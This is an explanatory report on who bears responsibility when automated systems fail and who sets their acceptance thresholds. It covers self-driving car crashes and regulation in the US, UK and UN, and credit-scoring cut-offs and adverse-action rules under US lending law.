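Elish traces part of the blame to how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when the handover goes wrong, by that standard only the pilot can have failed. More generally, whoever writes a release standard that tests the machine without its operator also decides in advance who will be blamed for a bad handover.

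Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiotherapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. When technicians typed certain commands quickly, a software fault made the machine deliver radiation while indicating it had not. Lawsuits and newspapers targeted the manufacturer. Elish points out that the public heard about the accidents nearly two years after the first, when investigators had already found fault with the manufacturer. Elish also notes that the technicians could not have known what was wrong. Elish chose these cases to illustrate an idea, so they can't show how common the pattern is, and they concern public perception more than legal liability.

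### The Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, a safety driver employed by Uber, sat at the wheel. Her job was to watch the road and take over if the automation failed.

Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, reconstruct the crash from the findings of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes. It detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but Uber had not programmed it to expect pedestrians outside a marked crossing, so it classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other". It first predicted a collision 1.5 seconds before impact and warned Vasquez 0.2 seconds before impact. She had looked down about six seconds before impact, allegedly at her phone, where police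 said a television show was playing. She took hold of the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

Uber's engineers had made choices that left more to the driver. The car was a Volvo with automatic emergency braking, which Uber disabled whenever its own software was driving. Elish cites reporting that the Volvo system would probably have stopped the car in time. The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), also describes "action suppression", a feature that held back hard braking for one second after the software detected an emergency. Uber feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently, so it accepted slower reactions to real dangers in return for fewer false alarms. It relied on the driver to respond during that second, but the system did not alert her. A few months earlier,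 Uber had also cut the crew of each test car from two people to one.

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and a lack of measures against automation complacency, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. It also criticised Arizona's oversight of testing.

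Days after the crash, before these findings, Tempe's police chief said that Uber would probably not be at fault. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. No court found Uber liable, but Htin notes that it reached a civil settlement with Herzberg's family, so Chiodo and colleagues overstate when they write that it escaped all legal liability.

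The case fits Elish's description only in part. Vasquez could hardly have reacted to the car's warning, but the NTSB concluded that she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or soften the impact if she had been watching the road. Uber also failed, but the state prosecuted only Vasquez.

### How people divide the blame

Experiments suggest that this outcome matches many people's intuitions. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people about hypothetical crashes that killed a pedestrian. In each, a main driver and a second driver shared control of the car, and either could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine both made mistakes, as in Tempe, participants blamed the machine less. Awad and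 colleagues worry that juries would therefore be too lenient towards faulty automation, and suggest that legislators may need to set safety standards themselves.

Liu and Du (2022) found harsher attitudes to machines in *Blame Attribution Asymmetry in Human–Automation Cooperation*, which reports four experiments with 1,045 participants. They described equivalent crashes of partly automated cars, some caused by the human and some by the automation. Participants blamed the automation and its creators more, and thought that victims of its crashes deserved more compensation. This is compatible with the earlier result because each of Liu and Du's crashes had a single culprit. A developer may face more anger than a driver when its system alone fails, but less when a careless human shares the blame.

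Beckers, Siebert and colleagues found that participants held the driver primarily responsible for a crash even though they recognised that automation had made drivers less able to prevent it (*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*, 2022).

All of these participants read short invented stories that told them who had made which mistake. In a real case, lawyers dispute those facts, and jurors hear days of expert evidence before they deliberate. Juries can also split the blame, as one in Florida did in 2025 when it assigned a third of the fault to Tesla in *Benavides v. Tesla*.

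### Could the person have prevented the error?

Blaming the operator makes more sense if the operator could have done something, and lawmakers often assume that they could. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, note that more than forty US government policies require human involvement in algorithmic decisions. They call the reasoning behind many such rules the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A regulator sees that an algorithm is weak at something, adds a person who is good at it, and expects the strengths of both. But the combination has its own problems, such as handovers and misplaced trust. Crootof and colleagues argue that regulators often set up both the person and the wider system to fail.

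Crootof and colleagues also distinguish several jobs that a "human in the loop" might have, including correcting errors, giving reasons for a decision, slowing the process down, and only being accountable for it. Some humans are merely a "warm body". A safety driver whose real function is to be accountable may lack what she needs to correct errors, which is why they want lawmakers to specify which job the human has.

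Chiodo and colleagues classify shared decisions by how much the person can change the result. Borrowing from computability theory, they treat the AI as a program that can put questions to a human, and they call a question "real" only if different answers could lead to different outputs. In "trivial monitoring" there are no real questions, and the person can only let the program run or stop it. In "endpoint action" there is exactly one real question, and the answer is the final output. In "involved interaction" there are several, with no limit fixed in advance. They class the Uber safety driver's role as trivial monitoring, which is somewhat harsh because she could steer as well as brake.

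Even a person with a real decision to make may lack the time, information or authority to make it well. Chiodo and colleagues give the example of the 2019 fire at Notre-Dame, where the alarm system depended on people in the same way, though it was not AI. The message contained only the word "fire", without the exact location. The employee who received it was on his third day in the job, and the guard he sent climbed to the attic of the wrong building. More than 30 minutes passed before anyone called the fire brigade.

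People's attention fades when they watch passively for long periods and nothing happens. They also defer to machines that they have good reason to distrust. Htin describes a 2016 experiment in which a robot guided participants through a simulated fire. The robot had malfunctioned earlier, yet every participant followed it towards a blocked exit and ignored a clearly marked safe one.

Giving the person more influence would help, but Chiodo and colleagues warn that after a long exchange between a doctor and an AI, it may be impossible to say whose contribution caused an error. They suggest that courts could learn from British asbestos cases, in which nobody could tell which employer's fibres had caused a worker's cancer. In 2006 the House of Lords made each employer pay in proportion to the exposure it was responsible for. Within months, Parliament overrode this for mesothelioma, the cancer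 in question, and let victims claim the full amount from any one of the employers. Applied to AI, the Lords' rule would make the vendor, the hospital and the doctor each pay for the risk they added, while Parliament's rule would let the patient claim the full amount from one of them instead of having to pursue all three.

Some operators, however, do have control, and they need a reason to use it. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had people work with an automated aid that sometimes missed events or gave wrong advice. Participants who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions were less likely to miss those events or follow the wrong advice. If the law excused every operator because monitoring is hard, a driver in Vasquez's position would have less reason to put the phone away.

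A rule could instead depend on how much control the particular operator had. Silva Urdaneta proposes this for Spain and France in an article summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability* (2026). An operator has effective control only with access to the relevant information, a working understanding of the system, a real possibility of contradicting it, and the power to intervene. The claimant must still prove causation. If the operator lacked control, the vendor isn't automatically liable, because the court has to find out who did control the conditions that mattered.

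On this test, Vasquez had a good deal of control because she could see the road and reach the brake, though her training and the long stretches of inactivity would count in her favour. The doctor in the sepsis example had very little control, because there was no alert to act on and the doctor may not have known the cut-off. The court would then have to ask why the vendor chose 0.20 and why the hospital kept it.

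## Self-driving vehicles: who decides that a car drives safely enough?

Carmakers sell two kinds of system that can steer, brake and accelerate for long stretches. With driver assistance, the driver must watch the road throughout and correct the car's mistakes. With automated driving, the system does all the driving within set limits, such as certain roads or weather, and the person in the driving seat may look away. Lawmakers usually distinguish the two using a scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body. The scale runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (a car that can drive itself anywhere).

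| Level | What the person must do while the system is on | Who answers for the driving |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (assistance) | Watch the road and step in at any moment | The driver |
| 3 (automated) | Be ready to take over when the car asks | The developer, until the person takes over or should have done |
| 4 (automated) | Nothing, within the system's limits | The developer or fleet company |

The last column is a simplification. It fits Britain's new law, but the answer for Levels 3 and 4 is still unsettled in many other places. The users are drivers and passengers, while pedestrians and cyclists are affected people who never chose the system.

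The developer has much the same control over the software at every level of automation. The developer decides on which roads the system will switch on, what probability the software must assign to an obstacle before it brakes, and how long a driver may look away before a warning sounds. It can change all these settings overnight with a software update. At Level 2, the driver is still responsible for the result. Frank Mütze of the European Transport Safety Council, a road-safety group, complains in ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* that the car may take over more of the driving while the human "remains 100% legally responsible". A company whose system can nearly drive itself therefore has a reason to keep calling it assistance.

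American crash investigators have mostly accepted this division. In March 2026 the NTSB, which also investigated the Uber crash in Tempe, reported on two fatal crashes of cars using Level 2 systems. It blamed drivers who had relied too heavily on the automation, according to the law firm Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026). But the NTSB also recommended that the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), write safety rules for Level 2 systems. Such rules would put some of the duty on the companies that design the systems.

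### Benavides v. Tesla

A Florida jury divided the blame differently. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign and a red light at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who had been standing beside the Chevrolet, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

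McGee settled with the victims separately, so Tesla was the only defendant at the 2025 trial. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla had designed Autopilot for motorways but let drivers switch it on elsewhere. They also argued that the car did too little to check that the driver was watching, and that Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, had led people to trust the system too much. McGee testified that he had trusted it too much. Tesla replied that he alone had caused the crash. He was speeding, he was looking for his phone, and his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control. Tesla added that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash.

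Two of the complaints against Tesla concern acceptance thresholds. One is that Tesla let Autopilot run on a road with junctions, which implies that the system is good enough for such roads. The other concerns how long a driver may look away before the car reacts, which is an operating cut-off. Tesla set both thresholds and McGee could not change them, although he could have kept his eyes on the road.

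The jury valued the victims' losses at about $129 million and assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. In Florida each party normally pays only for its own share of the fault, so Tesla owed about $43 million. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, the manufacturer of a defective car would owe the victims the whole $129 million.

The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating the victim. Only Tesla has to pay these, so it owes $243 million in total, nearly twice the victims' losses. With compensation alone, Tesla would have paid for only a third of those losses, like the vendor in the sepsis example, which bore only part of the harm from a missed case.

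Tesla may not have to pay this amount, because it appealed after the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026. 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a brief that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed on 9 July in support of Tesla. They asked the federal appeals court to throw out the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which they say Florida law requires. They also argued that very large punitive awards discourage useful innovation. The cap would lower the award only if the court multiplied Tesla's own share of the compensation, which would give just under $130 million, because three times the victims' full losses is far more than the $200 million in punitive damages the jury awarded. A Florida senator also proposed a bill to restrict punitive damages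 against makers of driver-assistance systems, but it stalled in committee in March.

Few such cases reach a jury. In September 2026 Tesla settled a lawsuit over a Model S that hit a parked fire engine in California in 2023 while on Autopilot, killing the driver and badly injuring his brother. The judge had allowed the family to argue that Tesla misled buyers about what the system could do. IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) attributes the settlement to that ruling. This is plausible, but the terms are confidential. Settlements cost the developer money, but the public learns little from them about how the developer chose its thresholds.

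### Britain's "careful and competent" driver

Under the UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the government decides whether a self-driving car can be released. The Secretary of State for Transport may authorise a vehicle if it can drive itself "safely and legally" in the places and conditions it is meant for. When judging safety, the minister must pay particular regard to a statement of safety principles but is not bound by it. The statement aims to ensure that self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and that the roads are safer with them than without them. The minister must consult the industry, road users and safety groups about the statement. Both Houses of Parliament must also approve it, and few other AI systems have a release standard that elected politicians vote on.

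The Act also moves accountability to the company. Each authorised vehicle needs an "authorised self-driving entity", which is responsible for how the vehicle drives, as Shakespeare Martineau's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* explains. This will usually be the manufacturer or the software developer. The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who can take control but is not driving. The UK Parliament gave this person immunity from prosecution for the way the car drives, with some exceptions. If the car runs a red light, for example, the user-in-charge has committed no offence. But if the car prompts them to take over and they fail to do so in the allotted time, they become responsible for the driving again.

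Compensation works separately. Under an act from 2018, the insurer pays the victims of a crash that a self-driving car causes, so an injured pedestrian doesn't have to find the software error. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

The Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform in England and Wales and in Scotland, had compared three possible standards:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
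- as safe as a human driver who never causes a crash through their own fault
- safer, overall, than the average human driver

The second test is the strictest, because even careful drivers occasionally cause a crash. The third is the weakest, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or on the phone. Suppose that such people do a tenth of all driving but cause 40% of crashes. Everyone else then does 90% of the driving and causes 60% of the crashes, a rate one third below the average. A car that crashed 20% less often than average would pass the third test but still be more dangerous than an attentive human. Everyone the Law Commissions consulted wanted self-driving cars to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about how much safer, so the commissions left the choice to ministers.

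In June 2026 the government chose the lower of the two standards the Act allows. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) proposes ten principles and requires safety "equivalent to" that of careful and competent drivers, rather than higher. Its two main reasons are that nobody has defined a higher standard that could be measured, and that adding British requirements to the international ones would delay cars that might save lives. In the terms of the release calculation, the department is counting the harm of a needless delay, which developers also have an interest in pointing out.

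Some respondents to the department thought this bar too low. They pointed out that being careful and competent is not a demanding standard even for humans, and that machines react faster and cannot be drunk. The Department for Transport's summary of an earlier call for evidence reports another objection, that the public expects far more of self-driving cars than of drivers, as it already does of trains and aircraft. Others thought the comparison would require an unmanageable amount of data and testing. In six workshops the department commissioned, members of the public gave the standard moderate support but often found the phrase "careful and competent" ambiguous. They liked it more once they understood that it meant better than average.

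The call for evidence drew only 80 responses. Seven came from vehicle developers or manufacturers, eleven from safety and road-user groups and none from disability groups, even though disabled pedestrians are among those most at risk. The later consultation on the draft statement of safety principles was open until September 2026. The government intends to put the final statement to Parliament in 2027 (Lightwood, 2026, *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*).

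### Why Britain chose behaviours over crash statistics

The draft principles describe how a car should drive. It should, for example, keep control at all times, anticipate hazards, behave predictably and take particular care around pedestrians and cyclists. Some respondents had wanted a numerical target instead, such as having a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers.

The department's strongest reason for refusing is that developers could not produce the evidence in time. British roads see roughly five deaths per billion vehicle miles. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would cause an average of three deaths in 600 million miles, but would still have about a 5% chance of causing none. Even 600 million miles without a death would therefore be barely enough to show, at the usual level of confidence, that a fleet was safer than human drivers. British trials will be far smaller.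 Minor collisions are more frequent, so measuring their rate takes fewer miles, but police records miss many of them, and crash rates differ a lot between kinds of road. Crash figures also arrive too late, because the minister has to decide before the cars are in use.

Assessors can test a car's driving behaviour straight away, in simulation, on a track and on real roads. The agency that runs Britain's driving tests has adapted its examiners' framework for this purpose. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more exact benchmark for automated lane-keeping. It would compare the system with a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

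The approach assumes, as the department openly states, that cars which behave like careful and competent drivers will collectively be as safe as those drivers. A human who drives well for an hour with an examiner can probably also recognise a person pushing a bicycle across the road. Uber's test car could hold its lane for 19 minutes but could not reliably recognise such a person. A machine can do well on every behaviour in the test and still fail in a situation that no examiner thought to include. The Act partly covers this risk by requiring the minister to assess the whole fleet's performance every year, but this happens after the cars are released.

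The draft also leaves out the moment when the car hands control back to a human, which the department intends to regulate elsewhere because the statement is about whether the vehicle can drive itself. This makes legal sense, but the handover is when the person and the machine really share the driving. Someone who has been watching a film has to look up, understand the traffic and steer within the number of seconds the developer has chosen. If that is too short, the car might pass the safety test and the user-in-charge might still lose their immunity. Elish found the same gap in the certification of aircraft autopilots. A good rule would require the handover to be tested with ordinary, distracted people and hold the developer responsible for a crash caused by too short a warning.

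### The UN regulation

In June 2026 a UN forum that sets vehicle standards approved requirements for automated driving. Their general aim is a level of safety at least equal to that of a competent and careful human driver, which matches Britain's wording. The manufacturer must run an audited safety management system, show through a safety case that the car poses no "unreasonable risk", and monitor and report on its cars after release.

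Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that the rules contain no numerical pass mark. They say, for example, that the car's driving "shall not cause a collision", but give no figure for how often it may fall short. A proposed revision of the *ADS guidance and interpretation document* from UNECE, the UN body that hosts the forum, would have each manufacturer explain how it determines and applies the "competent and careful" standard. One might compare its car with a mathematical model of a good driver and another might use a list of behaviours, without the guidance presuming either method to be better. Each manufacturer would therefore propose what the standard means for its own car.

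In Europe an approval authority then has to accept or reject the argument before the car goes on sale. How strict the standard is in practice will depend on whether the authority's engineers know enough to challenge a company that has spent years on its system.

The forum adopted the rules in two legal forms. One is a UN Regulation for countries that approve vehicles in advance, including Britain and the EU's members. In a formal notice of 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave the participating countries six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) expected the rules to take effect in about a month, which was too early for this regulation. The other form is a Global Technical Regulation, which the United States also supported. It has no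 force in American law until NHTSA writes its own rule, and Sidley thinks the US will almost certainly not copy the text.

### Self-certification in the United States

American manufacturers certify their own cars as meeting federal safety standards and do not need approval before selling them, though NHTSA can investigate and order a recall afterwards. The standards cover features such as brakes, mirrors and crash protection, but none yet defines how well an automated system must drive. A car with no steering wheel violates some of these standards, so its maker has to ask for an exemption. *Musk's Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards* (Bode, 2026), a critical commentary, describes how Tesla put its Cybercab taxis on the road in Austin without seeking an exemption, which led to an NHTSA investigation in September 2026. Zoox, a rival owned by Amazon, had applied for and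 received one.

The US House of Representatives' bill, the *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), would add a national requirement that a company write a safety case before selling an automated car, concluding that the car poses no unreasonable risk. The safety case would have to include the "acceptance criteria used by the manufacturer" in judging the car's performance. The company would choose those criteria, decide that the car met them and start selling. NHTSA would see the safety case if it asked. At Level 3, the car would have to give the person "sufficient lead time" to take over, but the bill doesn't specify how many seconds.

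Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, called these provisions "problematic" because companies would not have to submit their safety cases routinely, Smart Cities Dive reported from a hearing on the draft. NHTSA would have no reason to ask for a safety case until it knew that something was wrong. The bill's supporters can answer that companies would at least have to write the argument down, which federal law does not require today, and that a false one would be powerful evidence in a lawsuit. The bill would also let NHTSA set rules on what a safety case must contain and what skills a car must have. Both points are fair, but submitting the document routinely would take companies very little extra work once they had written it.

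The bill's prospects are poor for now. A House subcommittee approved it 12 to 11 on 10 February 2026, but by June the parties on the full committee had not agreed on it (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*). The committee's leaders hoped to attach the bill to a large highway package, but Ogozalek (2026) reported in July, in *Graves*, that the package would not reach the House floor before the August recess.

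That package contains a stricter rule for self-driving trucks, which a different House committee approved by 62 votes to 2. The full House had not passed it, although the title of the article by Peters and colleagues suggests otherwise. The Department of Transportation would have two years to write a national standard requiring manufacturers to show that a truck performs at least as safely as a human-driven one. For cars, the SELF DRIVE Act requires only that the risk be reasonable, with no comparison to human driving, and the manufacturer is the first to judge whether it is.

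California does require permission. Under rules from April 2026, a company must test its cars first with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to run a commercial service (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Each phase requires at least 50,000 miles for a car and 500,000 for a heavy truck, and the company must also prepare a safety case. These are far too few miles to measure the risk of death. At the average American rate of about 12 deaths per billion miles, human drivers would cause 0.0006 deaths on average over 50,000 miles. This much testing can show that a car copes with ordinary traffic, but the company has to use the safety case to argue that the car rarely does something terrible.

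Police in California used to have nobody to ticket when a driverless car made an illegal turn. Under the California rules, they can now send the manufacturer a "notice of AV noncompliance". If safety requires it, the state can also limit how many cars the company runs, and where, how fast and in what weather they drive. For a taxi company, losing half its fleet for a month might matter more than a fine. The SELF DRIVE Act would override state laws on self-driving cars, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026), so parts of this system could disappear if Congress passed it.

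### Is a better average enough?

The best evidence that an automated car can drive more safely than people comes from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. Its researchers compared the cars' crash rates over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025, with those of human drivers in the same cities. The main results, which the Department for Transport cites, were 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries, 92% fewer that injured pedestrians, and 82% fewer that injured cyclists, and likewise for motorcyclists. The company later reported 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries over 127 million miles, up to September 2025.

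In a separate comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries than the overall driving population. Insurance claims are a useful check because they do not depend on police reports. Waymo supplied the data for both studies, but the differences are too large for small flaws in the method to explain.

The results, however, compare the cars with the average for all human drivers, including drunk ones, while Britain's standard is a careful driver. An 85% reduction would probably meet that standard too, since drunk and distracted drivers cause less than 85% of serious crashes by every common estimate. Deaths are harder to judge because they are rare. At American rates, human drivers would cause only about 1.5 deaths in 127 million miles, so a fleet that was no safer could easily have caused none. The figures also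 cover only one company's cars in a few mostly sunny cities. In May 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation into another developer, Avride, after crashes in Texas in which its cars had trouble changing lanes and responding to other vehicles.

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, accepts that self-driving cars should be safer than human drivers on average, but argues in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2022) that this is not enough. One of his reasons is that an average can hide a shift of risk from one group to another. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 100 people a year, including 20 pedestrians, and robotaxis would kill 80, including 30 pedestrians. Total deaths would fall by a fifth, but pedestrians would face more danger for the sake of riders' safety, without having been asked. The British draft includes a principle that rules out any disproportionate increase in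 risk to one group of road users. Waymo's record looks good on this measure too, because pedestrians and cyclists benefit about as much as everyone else.

Koopman's other main reason is that a company should not be able to use statistics to excuse a dangerous act by its software, just as 30 years of safe driving cannot excuse a driver who runs a red light and kills someone. In late 2025 Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past school buses in Austin that had stopped to let children on or off, which is illegal and dangerous. No one was injured, and the incidents barely affected the company's averages. To change the software, Waymo issued a recall that a regulator looking only at the averages would have had no reason to request.

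The argument against Koopman is that caution also causes deaths. If a fleet really would cause 80 deaths a year instead of 100, each year of delay results in 20 more deaths. This is a strong reason not to demand perfection before release, but it doesn't justify leaving a known fault in place, because the company can usually correct the fault and keep most of the benefit. A sensible rule would compare the fleet's average safety with that of careful drivers to decide whether it may operate, and use individual violations to decide what the company must fix and how quickly.

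### Carmakers that promised to pay

A company confident in its system could offer to pay for the crashes the system causes. In 2015 Volvo's chief executive, Håkan Samuelsson, promised that the company would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was driving itself. Over the following decade, the cars Volvo sold offered only driver assistance, so the promise almost never applied.

In 2022, Mercedes-Benz began selling Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system for motorways, in Germany, and it said it would take responsibility for crashes the system caused. At first, the system worked only in slow traffic. Mercedes probably set such narrow limits in part because it had accepted this responsibility, since a company that expects to pay for its system's mistakes has good reason to restrict the system to places where it rarely makes them. Few customers bought Drive Pilot, and Mercedes left it out of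 the S-Class it updated in early 2026.

Such promises add less than they seem to. A manufacturer is already liable for a defective car in most countries, so the promise would mainly help victims by removing the need to prove the defect. A statement to journalists also may not bind the company in court. The promise applies only while the system is driving, so after a crash somebody has to establish whether the car or the person was in control, possibly to within a second. The new UN rules require automated cars to carry a recorder whose data the authorities can read, so victims would not have to rely on the manufacturer's account.

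## Credit scoring: who sets the cut-off, and who answers for a refusal?

A company that sells credit scores lets lenders choose the most important setting, the cut-off, whereas a carmaker controls nearly every setting in its cars. The score estimates how likely somebody is to fall behind on their debts, and the lender decides the lowest score it will accept. The lender is therefore the user of the score. The applicant is an affected person, who seldom chose the score and may never see it.

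The score's developer, such as FICO in the United States or SCHUFA in Germany, chooses the data and the outcome to predict, typically whether a borrower falls at least 90 days behind on a payment within about two years. This definition puts someone who fell that far behind and then cleared the debt in the same class as someone who never paid again.

Sometimes a third party also influences the cut-off. American mortgage lenders sell many of their loans, and the buyer or guarantor may set its own minimum score. For years Fannie Mae, one of the largest buyers, would not take most loans to people who scored below 620. A lender that wanted to sell its loans had little reason to set a lower cut-off.

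### A lender's cut-off in numbers

Suppose a lender earns $500 on each repaid loan, loses $4,500 on each default, and receives 1,000 applications in each score band. By the formula for cost-based cut-offs, it breaks even when the probability of default is 500 / (500 + 4,500), or 10%.

| Score | Share who would default | Lender's result if it accepts all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 720–759 | 3% | +$350,000 |
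| 680–719 | 6% | +$200,000 |
| 640–679 | 9% | +$50,000 |
| 600–639 | 14% | −$200,000 |
| 560–599 | 22% | −$600,000 |

The lender sets its cut-off at 640. In the band just below, 860 of the 1,000 people it refuses would have repaid. The lender counts each of them only as $500 of lost profit and leaves out their own losses, such as paying more for credit elsewhere or having to turn down a job because they have no car. If refusal costs each of them $300, they lose $258,000 in total, more than the $200,000 the lender saves by refusing the whole band.

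That does not prove the cut-off is too high, because the lender also leaves out the harm that default does to borrowers through collection fees and a damaged credit record. If each of the 140 defaults cost the borrower $1,000, the borrowers' net gain from the loans would fall to $118,000, and refusing the band would be better overall. Someone would have to estimate these costs to know whether the cut-off is too high, and the lender has little commercial reason to do so.

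The cut-off also depends on the price of the loan. A lender that charged enough to earn $800 on each good loan would break even at a default rate of about 15%, so it would accept people in the 600–639 band, assuming the higher payments did not cause more of them to default. A lender that sold every loan for a $200 fee and bore none of the losses would want to accept everybody, which is the main reason for a loan buyer to set a minimum score.

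Lenders also get one-sided feedback, because they find out which borrowers defaulted but not which refused applicants would have repaid. A hospital can look up what happened to patients who triggered no alert, but a lender would have to deliberately accept some applicants below its cut-off to learn whether they repay. For the lender in this example, lending to 100 randomly chosen applicants in the 600–639 band would cost about $20,000.

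### What an American lender must tell the people it refuses

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bans discrimination in lending, and Regulation B implements it. A lender that refuses an application must give the applicant its main reasons or tell them they can ask for the reasons. Under Regulation B's adverse-action rule, the lender cannot just say that the applicant missed a qualifying score and must name what lowered the score.

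According to official commentary from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator responsible for these rules, the reasons must accurately describe the factors "actually considered or scored", and listing more than four is unlikely to help. One method the CFPB accepts is to compare the applicant with people who scored at or just above the cut-off, and name the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below them. This suits a traditional scorecard, which awards separate points for each factor. A model with hundreds of interacting variables has no such points, so developers estimate each factor's influence, and different methods can produce different reasons.

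The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant, so the letter may give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too short. But the reason must be the real one. Under Regulation B's appendix of sample forms, a lender does not satisfy the rule by ticking the closest reason on a standard list.

A lender that buys its model owes the same explanation. FedFin (2022), a financial policy consultancy, summarised the CFPB's position as making lenders responsible even when third parties provide their underwriting models. The CFPB had just stated in a circular on complex algorithms, quoted by the law firm Krieg DeVault, that a lender could not excuse itself because its technology was "too complicated or opaque to understand". The CFPB (2023) then issued a circular on whether lenders that use AI may rely on the sample checklists when the listed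 reasons are not the true ones.

The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The duty remains because, as the consumer law group NCLC (2025) points out, the withdrawal did not change the statutes, regulations or official interpretations. A lender that cannot explain its vendor's model still breaks the law if it guesses at the reasons it gives for a refusal. But lenders no longer have a plain official warning against this, and the CFPB said that it would not prioritise enforcing the withdrawn guidance.

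A second American law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires the lender to give the applicant a notice when a refusal is based even partly on a credit report, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA*. The notice must name the credit bureau that supplied the report and state that the bureau did not make the decision and cannot explain the reasons for it.

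### The Earnest settlement

In July 2025 Earnest Operations, a student loan company, agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations about its lending algorithms (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). One of Earnest's models used the "Cohort Default Rate", the average rate at which borrowers from a particular college default, so an applicant who had never missed a payment could do worse because others from the same college had defaulted. The state alleged that this variable penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones, in both approvals and loan terms.

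It also alleged that Earnest had not tested its models for such effects, had trained them on arbitrary human decisions, and had sent inaccurate refusal notices. A college's default rate may well help predict who repays, so a lender considering only its profits could have good reason to use it. Earnest agreed to drop the variable and to report regularly to the state. No court ruled on the allegations.

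Earnest also had "knockout rules" as part of a three-stage algorithmic process (ABA Banking Journal's *Mass. AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M*, 2025). One rule automatically refused applicants because of their immigration status, whatever their finances. The company agreed to drop this rule too. Massachusetts may now be stricter on this point than the federal government, because in January 2026 the CFPB withdrew a joint statement on lenders' use of immigration status (Steptoe's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance on Immigrant Fair Lending*).

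The state held Earnest responsible for both the models and the decisions, so there was no vendor to blame. A lender that bought a score containing the same variable, however, might not know the variable was there.

### What federal regulators changed in 2026

The claim about the college variable alleged "disparate impact", meaning that a seemingly neutral practice harms one group more than another without sufficient justification, whether or not anyone intended the harm. Regulation B recognised such claims for decades under the name "effects test". The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* records a final rule of 22 April 2026, effective 21 July, that removed the test and stated that ECOA does not recognise disparate-impact liability.

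This may be the most important recent change for acceptance thresholds. In a refusal notice, the lender only has to describe its decision. Under the effects test, a lender whose minimum score of 640 excluded far more Black applicants than white ones might have had to justify that cut-off. Under the new rule, the cut-off breaches ECOA only if the lender meant to discriminate. Mortgage applicants can also turn to the Fair Housing Act, under which the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims in 2015, but people seeking car loans or credit cards cannot.

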